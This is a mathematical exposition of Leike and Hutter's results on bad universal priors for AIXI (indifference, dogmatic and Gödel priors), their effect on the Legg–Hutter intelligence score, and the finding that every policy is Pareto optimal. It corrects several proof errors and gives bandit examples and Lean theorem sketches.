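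### The indifference prior

The first construction needs a finite lifetime $m$, meaning that rewards after step $m$ have no weight. The theorem states that some universal mixture $\xi'$ then makes every policy optimal.

Suppose first that there are two actions, 0 and 1. Let $U$ be a universal machine with mixture $\xi$, and define a new machine $U'$ whose programs consist of an $m$-bit mask $s$ followed by a program $p$ for $U$. $U'$ runs $p$, but flips the agent's action at step $k$ whenever the $k$-th bit of $s$ is 1. It flips nothing after step $m$. The all-zero mask leaves every program unchanged, so $U'$ is universal too.

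Write $\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability of the first $t$ percepts given the first $t$ actions. Each mask contributes a factor of $2^{-m}$, so for $t \le m$ the new mixture is

$$\xi'(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{s} 2^{-m}\, \xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t} \oplus s_{1:t}),$$

where $\oplus$ flips the actions that the mask selects. As $s$ runs through all the masks, $a_{1:t} \oplus s_{1:t}$ runs through all action sequences of length $t$ and reaches each equally often. This is true whatever $a_{1:t}$ is, so the sum does not depend on the agent's actions. Since later rewards have no weight, every policy has the same value after every history.

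Suppose the lifetime is one step and $\xi$ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 after action 0 and 0.2 after action 1. Under $\xi'$ the probability is $\tfrac12(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.4$ after either action. With a longer lifetime the agent may learn something about the earlier mask bits, but each step has its own bit, so this never helps it choose the next action.

A formal version has to fill two gaps. First, Leike and Hutter carry out the calculation only for histories of length exactly $m$. If percepts never stopped, the probabilities of shorter histories would follow by addition, but percepts can stop in a semimeasure, so the proof needs the calculation for every $t \le m$. Second, for more than two actions, they replace flipping by addition in a cyclic group and leave the coding of the masks to the reader. With three actions and one step, for example, the proof needs three masks of equal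 weight. The machine can use the two-bit codes 00, 01 and 10 for these and print nothing after 11, since semimeasures may lose probability. The thesis version also gives its masks, which have $m-1$ bits, a factor of $2^{-m-1}$ instead of $2^{-(m-1)}$, but the conclusion still holds because every mask gets the same factor.

The construction is artificial, as Leike and Hutter point out. The new machine has no programs of length $m$ or less, and it depends on the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives one step longer while the machine stays the same, the last action matters again.

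### The dogmatic prior

The second construction works for any lifetime. For any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ in which $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action after every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and has $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$. A history is consistent with $\pi$ if every action in it is the one $\pi$ would have taken.

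The proof uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. From the first deviation on, it gives reward 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". A program can approximate $\nu$ from below because it can compute $\pi$ and compare the agent's actions with it. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is a universal mixture, because the $\xi$ term still gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

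Now let $h$ be consistent with $\pi$. Then $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight of $\nu$:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The posterior weight of $\xi$ is the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Neither weight changes while the agent follows $\pi$, because the two components make identical predictions on that path.

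The value of a policy in $\xi'$ is the average of its values in $\nu$ and $\xi$ with these weights. For $\pi$ itself the two values are equal, so

$$V_{\xi'}^{\pi}(h) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}V_\xi^\pi(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}V_\xi^\pi(h) = V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon.$$

For a policy $\tilde\pi$ that takes some other action $\beta$ after $h$, the first component is worth nothing and the second is worth at most 1:

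$$V_{\xi'}^{\tilde\pi}(h\beta) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}(h\beta) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

Here $h\beta$ is the history $h$ followed by the action $\beta$. Every deviation is worth less than following $\pi$, which proves the theorem.

A proof assistant would still ask for several details:

- Leike and Hutter's lemma about combining mixtures requires rational weights, but the proof assumes only that $\varepsilon$ is computable. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by a smaller rational number fixes this and makes the theorem stronger.
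- The weights add up to more than 1 if $\varepsilon > 1$. The theorem is then trivial, because no value exceeds 1, but it needs a separate case.
- The theorem allows any universal mixture, while the proof needs $\xi$ to be lower semicomputable so that $\nu$ belongs to the class. The paper's definition of a universal prior does not guarantee this.
- The proof assumes that a percept with reward 0 exists. With the recursive value, $\nu$ could simply stop after a deviation, which is worth the same.

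Leike's thesis removes the third problem. It builds a punishing copy $\rho_\nu$ of each environment $\nu$ in the class, and gives the original mixture weight $\varepsilon$ and the mixture of copies weight $1-\varepsilon$. The mixture itself then no longer has to belong to the class. But the new proof has a slip of its own, in the formula for the prior weight of a copy:

$$w'(\rho_\nu) = (1-\varepsilon)\,w(\nu) + \varepsilon\,w(\rho_\nu).$$

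The punishing copy of $\rho_\nu$ is $\rho_\nu$ itself. So $\nu$ and $\rho_\nu$ have the same copy, and the formula usually assigns that copy two different weights. Defining the copy's weight as the sum of the contributions from all the environments that share it fixes the problem, and the thesis's check that the weights sum to 1 already uses this sum.

### A bandit player that never switches

The same construction works on the two-armed bandit. The left lever gives a reward with probability 0.5, and the right lever gives one with probability 0.8 in $\nu_1$ and 0.2 in $\nu_2$. Let $\xi$ give both environments weight 0.5, let $\pi$ always pull right, and let $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The posterior weight of the punishing environment is $1/1.05 \approx 0.952$, which leaves about 0.048 for $\xi$. Since $\xi$ predicts an average reward of 0.5 per pull of the left lever, switching to that lever is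 worth about 0.024. Switching would be worth only about 0.048 even if $\xi$ predicted a reward of 1 forever afterwards.

Suppose the true environment is $\nu_2$. As losses accumulate, the agent's expected value for the right lever falls towards 0.2 but never reaches 0.05. The agent therefore pulls right forever and collects 0.2 per pull when it could collect 0.5. An agent with the plain even prior would switch after a loss on the first pull. The dogmatic agent learns just as well that the right lever is poor, but pulling that lever gives it no evidence about whether the left lever leads to hell.

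An agent leaves only if the lever is much worse. Suppose the right lever gives a reward with probability 0.2 or 0.01, with even prior weights, and $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ as before. If the agent never gets a reward, the theorem covers its first seven pulls, after which the expected value drops below 0.05, but the agent pulls right 13 times before it switches. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the bound on the value of switching assumes that the expected reward under $\xi$ after the switch is the maximum.

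Leike and Hutter conclude that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any lever with a nonzero expected reward. This conclusion needs one step beyond the theorem, because the theorem's condition concerns the value that $\xi$ predicts, not the true value. The two values converge as the agent learns, so the predicted value has a positive minimum during the run, and a small enough $\varepsilon$ satisfies the condition throughout. In a random environment that minimum varies from run to run, so a fixed $\varepsilon$ keeps the agent on the lever only with high probability.

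They also consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a third of the possible reward, which is less than random guessing earns. They note that an agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception. A wrong prediction earns 0 at once, so the value this agent expects from that prediction falls towards 0, and the theorem's condition no longer holds. They instead explain the exception by saying that no threat of hell can deter such an agent, but in their construction hell starts with the very next reward, so it does affect this agent.

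### Imitating a policy, and an index that is off by one

In Corollary 8, Leike and Hutter use discounting and the dogmatic prior to imitate any computable policy $\pi$ to within any $\varepsilon > 0$ in value. If two policies act identically for the first $k$ steps, their starting values in any environment differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$, the share of the discount weight that comes after step $k$. They choose $k$ large enough that this share is below $\varepsilon$. They then choose an $\varepsilon' > 0$ that is below $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ for every history $h$ of length at most $k$, and apply the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon'$. Every policy that is optimal under this prior copies $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps, so its starting value is within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$'s. The same prior works for all environments, including uncomputable ones, because the bound requires only that the two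 policies take the same actions for those $k$ steps.

A suitable $\varepsilon'$ exists if $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ is positive for each of these finitely many histories. The value is usually positive, because the class contains an environment that produces the percepts in $h$ and then gives a positive reward forever. This requires some percept to have a positive reward, which the paper does not state here. But if the agent has a finite lifetime $m$, no discount weight remains after $m$ steps, so the value is 0 by convention and no positive $\varepsilon'$ lies below it.

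The proof fails for a two-step lifetime with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \tfrac12$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$. One step of imitation leaves half the weight uncovered, which is more than $\varepsilon$, so $k$ must be at least 2. The proof then requires a positive $\varepsilon'$ below the values after all histories of length 0, 1 and 2, but the value after two steps is 0. The corollary is still true, because copying two steps requires only histories of length 0 and 1, and a history of length 2 would matter only for a third action. In general, the proof should use the smallest suitable $k$, which never exceeds the lifetime, and only histories shorter than $k$.

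The same index makes Corollary 9 false. The corollary states that if $\Gamma_{m+1} = 0$ for some $m$, then for any policy $\pi$ there is a universal mixture in which $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action after every consistent history $h$ of length at most $m$. After a history of length $m$, no reward remains to be earned, so all actions are optimal. The claim holds for histories shorter than $m$, provided that $m$ is the actual lifetime and not a larger number that also satisfies $\Gamma_{m+1} = 0$.

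The October 2015 version of the paper contains this mistake, and Leike's thesis repeats it a year later with shifted indices. The thesis assumes $\Gamma_m = 0$ and makes the claim for histories before step $t$ for all $t \le m$, but it should require $t < m$.

Both versions also apply the dogmatic prior to "any" policy, although that theorem covers only computable ones. The repair is easy. Only finitely many histories occur within the lifetime, so a program can store the policy's actions for them in a table and do anything afterwards. A corrected statement in Lean could look like this, given suitable definitions and the assumption that some percept has a positive reward:

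```lean
theorem unique_action_within_lifetime
    (m : ℕ) (hm : Γ (m + 1) = 0) (π : DetPolicy) :
    ∃ ξ' : UniversalMixture, ∀ h : History,
      Consistent h π → 0 < Γ (h.length + 1) →
        ∀ a : Action, OptimalAction ξ' h a ↔ a = π h := by
  sorry
```

The condition `0 < Γ (h.length + 1)` requires some discount weight to remain after $h$. It replaces the bound on the length, so we don't have to decide which step counts as the last. The final line states that an action is optimal exactly when $\pi$ takes it. The thesis allows policies to randomize, and its version of Corollary 8, which covers "any computable policy", is false for policies that do. Suppose that $\pi$ chooses its first action by a fair coin toss. Every mixture has an optimal policy that does not randomize. In an environment where that policy's first action earns 1 forever and any other first action earns 0 forever, the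 optimal policy has value 1 and $\pi$ has value 0.5. The theorem and the finite-lifetime corollary in the thesis both include the word "deterministic", and this corollary needs it too.

### What happens to the intelligence score

Legg and Hutter defined their intelligence score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Leike and Hutter write the score of a policy $\pi$ as $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)$, the policy's starting value in the mixture $\xi$. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the measure as a formal and quantitative definition of intelligence, with AIXI as the upper bound. AIXI gets the top score by definition, but only if the test and the agent use the same mixture.

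No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes an environment that always pays 1 ("heaven") and one that always pays 0. Write $\underline\Upsilon_\xi$ and $\overline\Upsilon_\xi$ for the infimum and supremum of the possible scores. Leike and Hutter prove several results about how scores depend on $\xi$, which are easy to confuse because they differ mainly in what is given first and what may depend on it. In each row of the table, $\varepsilon > 0$ is also given at the start.

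| Result | Given | There is | Such that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 11 | a mixture $\xi$ and any policy $\pi$ | a computable policy | its score under $\xi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$'s |
| Corollary 13 | a mixture $\xi$ for the test | a mixture $\xi'$ for the agent | every $\xi'$-optimal policy scores below $\underline\Upsilon_\xi + \varepsilon$ on the test |
| Corollary 14 | one particular $\xi$-optimal policy | a mixture $\xi'$ for the test | that policy scores at most $\varepsilon$, while $\overline\Upsilon_{\xi'} \ge 1-\varepsilon$ |
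| Corollary 15 | a computable policy $\pi$ | a mixture $\xi'$ for the test | $\pi$ scores above $\overline\Upsilon_{\xi'} - \varepsilon$ |

Theorem 11 uses a program that copies the actions of $\pi$ from a lookup table for the first $k$ steps and then repeats one fixed action. Its score differs from that of $\pi$ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$, so computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, though none reaches it.

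Corollary 13 follows from Corollary 8 because some computable policy scores within $\varepsilon/2$ of the minimum, and a suitable prior makes AIXI imitate that policy within $\varepsilon/2$. The bandit is a small example. On a test that gives $\nu_1$ weight 0.1, always pulling left gets the top score of 0.5. The agent with the dogmatic prior for always pulling right scores 0.26, although it is optimal under its own prior.

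Corollary 14 keeps the agent fixed and changes the test. Let $a_1$ be the agent's first action, and let $\nu$ be an environment in which $a_1$ leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. In the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)\nu + \varepsilon\xi$, the agent scores at most $\varepsilon$ and any policy with a different first action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. The test is chosen after the agent's optimal policy is fixed, so no single test has to give every optimal policy a low score. Under the indifference prior every policy is optimal, so if all optimal policies scored low on a test, no policy would score high on it.

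Corollary 15 has a simpler proof than the paper's, which uses the dogmatic prior. If heaven has weight $1-\varepsilon$ and the old mixture has weight $\varepsilon$, every policy scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. The maximum is below 1, so every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of it. The same prior works for all policies, including uncomputable and randomizing ones. The corollary therefore means little by itself, since a policy can come close to the top score just because all the scores are close together. A more informative result uses an environment that gives reward 1 while the agent follows $\pi$ and 0 forever after the first deviation. If this environment has weight $1-\varepsilon$, then $\pi$ scores at least $1-\varepsilon$, while every policy with a different first action scores at most $\varepsilon$.

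The possible scores of deterministic policies can have large gaps. If one environment has weight 0.999 and sends the agent to heaven or hell according to its first action, no deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. Leike notes in the thesis that randomization removes these gaps. A policy can reach any score between the minimum and maximum by following a score maximizer with some probability and a score minimizer otherwise.

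This requires a single coin toss at the start, but a policy is a function of the history and has nowhere to store the result. Alexander, Quarel and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, give the exact construction. Let $P_i(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that policy $i$ gives to the actions in $h$. The mixture of policies with weights $w_i$ takes action $a$ after $h$ with probability

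$$\frac{\sum_i w_i P_i(ha)}{\sum_i w_i P_i(h)}.$$

An even mixture of "always left" and "always right" picks a lever at random on the first pull and then stays with it, because the first pull rules out the other policy. The formula gives 0/0 after a history that contains both levers, so Alexander and colleagues assign equal probabilities to all actions in that case. They prove that the mixture's score is the weighted average of the original policies' scores.

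Theorem 11 is also harder to prove when policies may randomize, because a table can hold only approximate probabilities. Leike's proof in the thesis allows each probability to be off by $(\varepsilon/3)^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $m = 2$, this allows an error of 100, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The proof then multiplies the errors at successive steps when it should add them. The argument works if the allowed error is $\varepsilon/(3m|\mathcal A|)$ instead, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions.

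### Are the bad machines unnatural?

One objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their priors should count as unnatural, and ask what would make a machine natural. One proposal is to require short compilers between the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine $U$. The table gives upper bounds on the compiler lengths, in bits, from the paper and the thesis. $K$ is the length of the shortest description on $U$, and the bounds in the middle column omit a constant.

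| Prior | For $U$ to imitate the bad machine | For the bad machine to imitate $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ | $\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ |
| Gödel | $K(U) + K(\mathrm{PA})$ | $0$ |

For the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the last column gives five bits, which is enough for the thesis's weights. The weights in the 2015 proof need six, because $\xi$ has weight only $\varepsilon/2$. Five extra bits would increase a predictor's loss by at most five bits over its whole existence, but they can make AIXI lose most of its reward at every step.

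A stricter limit does not help much. With a three-bit limit, one could still choose $\varepsilon = 1/8$, and AIXI would follow $\pi$ as long as the expected value of $\pi$ stayed above 0.125. The middle column is no obstacle for simple policies, since "always do nothing" has a very short description. The approach also presupposes a natural reference machine, which the search was meant to find.

The Gödel prior, which appears only in the thesis, shows that compiler length doesn't always reveal a harmful prior. It targets AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI, which runs only policies whose claimed values have a short proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA). The altered machine first spends some steps searching for a contradiction in PA. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high value; otherwise it behaves like $U$. If PA is consistent, the search never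 succeeds and the two machines compute the same function, so the compiler has length zero. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove any policy's claimed value on the altered machine, and AIXI*tl* has no policy to run.

Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define natural machines without a reference machine. He used compiler length to define the probability that one universal machine imitates another, then looked for a distribution over machines that stays the same under repeated imitation. Such a distribution would have given each machine a weight independent of the starting point, but Müller found that none exists.

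Averaging over all machines does not remove the choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, considers sequence prediction with a prior over universal machines, each of which supplies its own prior over sequences. He proves that the resulting mixtures are exactly the ordinary universal mixtures, so every universal prior, good or bad, is an average over universal machines for some weights. The arbitrary choice of a machine therefore becomes an arbitrary choice of weights. Young's partial answer is that if some machines are especially suitable for induction, the condition that singles them out has to restrict these weights.

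*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead suggests a convention in which everyone agrees on one reference machine and writes programs in their preferred languages through interpreters. The machine would be a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. This convention would keep the hidden constants in prediction theorems small and give an intelligence score the same meaning for everyone who used it. It would not show that the agreed machine gives AIXI a good prior, since five bits are enough for a bad one. However, Leike and Hutter's theorems prove only that bad priors exist, not that any particular simple machine has one.

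Alexander and colleagues propose symmetry between reward and punishment as a desirable property of the intelligence score. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each policy has a "dual" that acts as the original would if every reward had the opposite sign. One condition is that the score is 0 for every policy that is its own dual, such as a policy that ignores rewards. A seemingly stronger condition is that every policy and its dual have opposite scores. The two are equivalent, because an even mixture of a policy and its dual is its own dual, so the average of their scores must be 0 under the first condition.

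Symmetry rules out some of the absurd results. "Do nothing" ignores rewards, so it always scores 0 under a symmetric prior and cannot approach a high maximum. But symmetry does not rule out dogmatic priors in general. We can pair each punishing environment with its mirror image and restrict the pair so that the first reward is positive in one and negative in the other. Giving the two equal weight makes the prior symmetric, but the agent can tell from the first reward which of them it may be in. After that, the punishment works as before.

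Another reply is to accept the bad prior and correct it through training. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), no canonical universal machine exists, but very powerful agents such as AIXI score highly on any reference machine if they can train on samples before the test. The dogmatic construction gives a counterexample if training has a fixed length of $T$ steps. The punishing environment can behave exactly like $\xi$ for the first $T$ steps, whatever the agent does, and punish deviations from $\pi$ only afterwards. Training then leaves the posterior weights at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the agent follows $\pi$ from step $T+1$ as long as the expected value stays above $\varepsilon$. A comment in the forum discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* makes the same objection informally, saying that forced exploration is unnecessary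 with a good prior and that a bad prior can contain disasters the training period cannot rule out.

The counterexample works only if the prior is chosen after $T$ is fixed. An agent that explores forever has no last training step, so a prior cannot be designed to take effect only after training ends. Leike and Hutter therefore suggest adding exploration to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why AIXI without added exploration may never converge to optimal behaviour.

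## Why every policy is Pareto optimal

The Legg–Hutter score depends heavily on the prior, so a standard that uses no weights at all looks attractive. Pareto optimality compares policies one environment at a time. A policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates $\pi$ over a class $\mathcal M$ of environments if

$$V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \ge V_\nu^{\pi}\ \text{ for every } \nu \in \mathcal M \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_\rho^{\tilde\pi} > V_\rho^{\pi}\ \text{ for at least one } \rho \in \mathcal M,$$

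where a value written without a history is the value at the start. A policy is Pareto optimal in $\mathcal M$ if no policy dominates it.

The term "Pareto optimality" comes from economics, and is closely related to the statistical concept of an "admissible" estimator. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter describes it as a minimal requirement for anything that deserves to be called optimal. Every policy meets this requirement in the class of all computable environments.

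### Bayes-optimal policies

The positive result came first. In 2002 Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that a policy $\pi$ that is optimal in a mixture $\xi$ is Pareto optimal in the class that $\xi$ mixes. If some $\tilde\pi$ dominated $\pi$, then

$$V_\xi^{\tilde\pi} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^{\tilde\pi} \;>\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^{\pi} = V_\xi^{\pi} \;\ge\; V_\xi^{\tilde\pi},$$

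which is impossible. The strict inequality holds because every weight is positive, and the last step holds because $\pi$ maximizes value in $\xi$.

The theorem holds for any class, and the proof uses only values at the start. Lean defines an infinite sum that does not converge as 0, so a formal proof must also show that both sums converge. They converge because values are at most 1 and the weights have a finite sum.

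Hutter also states a version for values after an arbitrary history, and says the same proof works with posterior weights. That version needs a restriction, because a posterior weight can be 0. Suppose the first reward is 1 in $\nu_1$ and 0 in $\nu_2$, whatever the agent does. From the second step on, both levers give a reward of 0.5 in $\nu_1$, while in $\nu_2$ the left lever gives 1 and the right lever gives 0. After a first reward of 1, $\nu_2$ has no posterior weight, so pulling right forever is optimal in the mixture. Pulling left forever does equally well in $\nu_1$ and better in $\nu_2$, so it dominates pulling right from that history on. The theorem holds if the comparison covers only environments that give the history a positive probability. Hutter states this condition in the corresponding proof for sequence prediction.

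### One extra environment

Take the two-armed bandit again (the left lever pays 0.5 on average, the right one 0.8 in $\nu_1$ and 0.2 in $\nu_2$), now with a lifetime of three steps and $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma_3 = 1$, so that a policy's value is its average expected reward. Two policies both start by pulling right:

- "Stay" pulls right twice more after a win and left twice after a loss.
- "Switch" pulls left twice after a win and right twice after a loss.

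We now add a third environment $\mu$, whose first reward is 1 whatever the agent does. The remaining two rewards are both 1 if the second action is left, and both 0 otherwise.

| Environment | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$ | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| $\nu_2$ | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| $\mu$ | 1/3 | 1 |

Stay dominates Switch over the class $\{\nu_1, \nu_2\}$, but no longer does once $\mu$ is added, even though $\mu$ is unrelated to slot machines. This environment replays one history after which the two policies choose different actions (a winning pull on the right), then rewards the action Switch takes next.

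### The general proof

Theorem 18 of Leike and Hutter states that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all lower semicomputable environments. Their proof constructs, for any pair of policies, an environment that plays the same role as $\mu$ does for Stay and Switch.

Suppose that $\tilde\pi$ dominates $\pi$, and that both are deterministic. Let $h'$ be a history of length $k-1$ that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions. The separating environment $\mu$ gives the percepts in $h'$ for the first $k-1$ steps. If the next action is $\pi(h')$, it pays 1 forever, and otherwise it pays 0 forever. The two policies earn the same rewards up to step $k-1$, so

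$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} = \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}.$$

If $\Gamma_k > 0$, then $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ belongs to the class, $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate $\pi$.

Leike and Hutter give the difference in value as $\Gamma_k$, omitting the factor $1/\Gamma_1$ that their definition of value requires. In the three-step example, their formula gives 2, but values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The correct difference is 2/3. The proof uses only the sign of the difference, which the missing factor doesn't change, but a proof assistant would reject the equation.

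The existence of a suitable $h'$ takes more work. Leike and Hutter take an environment $\rho$ in which $\tilde\pi$ does strictly better, and choose the shortest history at which the policies differ and $\tilde\pi$ has the higher value in $\rho$. They infer that such a history exists from $\pi \ne \tilde\pi$. That is not enough by itself, since two different policies might differ only after histories that neither of them produces. The missing step is to split the value difference by the place where the policies first disagree. If $D$ is the set of histories that both can produce and after which they choose different actions, then

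$$V_\rho^{\tilde\pi} - V_\rho^{\pi} = \sum_{h \in D} \frac{\Gamma_{|h|+1}}{\Gamma_1}\,\rho(h)\,\bigl(V_\rho^{\tilde\pi}(h) - V_\rho^{\pi}(h)\bigr),$$

where $|h|$ is the length of $h$. To prove this, expand both values with the Bellman equation for $n$ steps. The part in which the policies still agree contributes at most $\Gamma_{n+1}/\Gamma_1$, which tends to 0. The left-hand side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive, and its history has all the required properties.

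For Stay and Switch in $\nu_1$, $D$ contains a right pull that wins and a right pull that loses. Stay is ahead by 0.3 after the win and behind by 0.3 after the loss, so the sum is $\tfrac23(0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.3) = 0.12$, which matches the table.

The proof can be shortened, because the rest of it needs only $\Gamma_k > 0$, not the claim that $\tilde\pi$ has the higher value after $h'$. For any shortest history in $D$, the policies agree for the first $k-1$ steps, so their values in $\rho$ differ by at most $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, by Leike and Hutter's Lemma 5. The values do differ, so $\Gamma_k$ is positive. The set $D$ is nonempty, because otherwise the same lemma would make the values equal.

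The environment $\mu$ is computable even when $\pi$ is not, because it depends on $\pi$ only through the finite history $h'$ and the single action $\pi(h')$. A program for $\mu$ can have both hard-coded, so it doesn't have to compute them. A formalizer should therefore state only that such a program exists. Claiming that an algorithm can turn each policy into its separating environment would be much stronger, and the theorem doesn't require it.

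The construction also uses percepts with rewards 0 and 1, which Leike and Hutter assume exist. Any two different rewards would do, since the value difference only shrinks in proportion to the gap between them. If every percept carries the same positive reward, $\mu$ can stop producing percepts instead of giving reward 0, which their class of environments allows. If every reward is 0, all policies have the same value. So Theorem 18 holds without the assumption, but the proof needs extra cases.

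### Policies that randomize

In his thesis, Leike extends the theorem to stochastic policies and to any class that contains all computable environments that never stop. The statement is correct, but the environment his proof uses to separate two policies does not always separate them.

He picks a history $h'$ and an action $\alpha$ that $\pi$ takes after $h'$ with higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does. As before, $\mu$ replays the percepts in $h'$, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is $\alpha$ and 0 forever otherwise. It ignores the actions before step $k$. This caused no problem for deterministic policies, because they could reach step $k$ in only one way. A policy that randomizes can reach it by several action sequences, and which of the two policies is more likely to take $\alpha$ may depend on the sequence.

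Suppose that both policies pull left first with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. On the second step, $\pi$ repeats its first action and $\tilde\pi$ takes the other one. After a left pull, $\pi$ always goes left again and $\tilde\pi$ always goes right, so we can take $h'$ to be a left pull with some percept, and $\alpha$ to be left. Leike's formula then gives $\pi$ an advantage of 0.4 times the remaining discount weight. In fact, $\pi$ pulls left on the second step with probability 0.4 and $\tilde\pi$ with probability 0.6, so the environment that should show that $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate $\pi$ favours $\tilde\pi$ instead.

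The formula has another gap because it multiplies both policies' probabilities of $\alpha$ by the probability that $\pi$ produces $h'$. This is correct only if $\tilde\pi$ produces $h'$ with the same probability, but the policies may already have differed earlier along $h'$.

One change to the environment and one to the choice of history repair the proof. Let $\mu$ pay 1 from step $k$ on only if all the earlier actions match those in $h'$ and the action at step $k$ is $\alpha$. And let $h'$ be a shortest history that $\pi$ can produce and after which the two policies give different probabilities to some action. Both policies then give the actions in $h'$ the same total probability $P > 0$, and

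$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\tilde\pi} = \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}\,P\,\bigl(\pi(\alpha \mid h') - \tilde\pi(\alpha \mid h')\bigr) > 0.$$

There must be an action $\alpha$ that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does, because the two sets of probabilities differ but both sum to 1. The lemma on policies that agree for a number of steps also holds for stochastic policies, so $\Gamma_k$ is positive for the same reason as before. In the example, $\pi$ now gets the extra reward with probability 0.4 and $\tilde\pi$ never gets it.

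### Smaller classes

If the class contains a single environment, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible starting value there. With $\nu_1$ alone and a discount that never runs out, this rules out every policy that has any chance of pulling left.

Pareto optimality can also rule out policies in an infinite class. Suppose that every environment has a third lever that acts like the left one, except that the agent gets a reward of 0 for that step. A policy that pulls this lever is dominated by one that pulls the left lever instead and afterwards behaves as if it had pulled the third. The second policy never gets less reward, and it gets more wherever the left lever gives a positive reward. The class can contain infinitely many such environments, but it cannot contain the separating ones, in which any action at any moment can decide all future rewards.

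The criterion can also be empty for classes smaller than the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter point out that their separating environment is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, which has finitely many internal states that the agent may not see. It has a chain of states that replays $h'$, followed by one state that gives reward 1 forever and one that gives reward 0 forever. The repaired version for stochastic policies needs a second chain to record that some earlier action did not match. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the latest observation reveals the state. This is generally not true of the separating environment, because the same observation can occur at several points in $h'$, so the proof does not cover the class of Markov decision processes.

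A formal statement can ask for exactly what the proof uses:

```lean
theorem every_policy_pareto_optimal
    (M : Set Environment)
    (hM : ∀ (h : History) (a : Action), separating h a ∈ M)
    (π : Policy) : ParetoOptimal M π := by
  sorry
```

Here `separating h a` is the repaired environment for history `h` and action `a`. The hypothesis `hM` requires only that the class contain all of these environments. The main theorem therefore does not involve computability. Separate lemmas can show that each separating environment is computable and has finitely many states.

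Pareto optimality is easy to achieve for predictors as well as agents. Hutter proves that the predictions of a Bayesian mixture are Pareto optimal when the score is the squared distance between predicted and true probabilities. But in the class of all computable distributions, a forecaster who gives a 0.7 chance of rain every day is also Pareto optimal. In the environment where it rains each day with probability 0.7, this forecaster is exactly right, and anyone who ever gives a different probability does worse. Hutter himself remarked that every search algorithm is Pareto optimal in the setting of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search algorithms do equally well when averaged uniformly over problems.

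AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is a policy that never does anything. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still listed Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results" in November 2025.

### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter did not regard plain Pareto optimality as sufficient. A large gain in many environments might be worth a small loss in a few, and plain Pareto optimality ignores such trades. His stronger criterion puts the weights back. A policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every policy $\tilde\pi$,

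$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal M} w(\nu)\,\bigl(V_\nu^{\pi} - V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\bigr) \ge 0.$$

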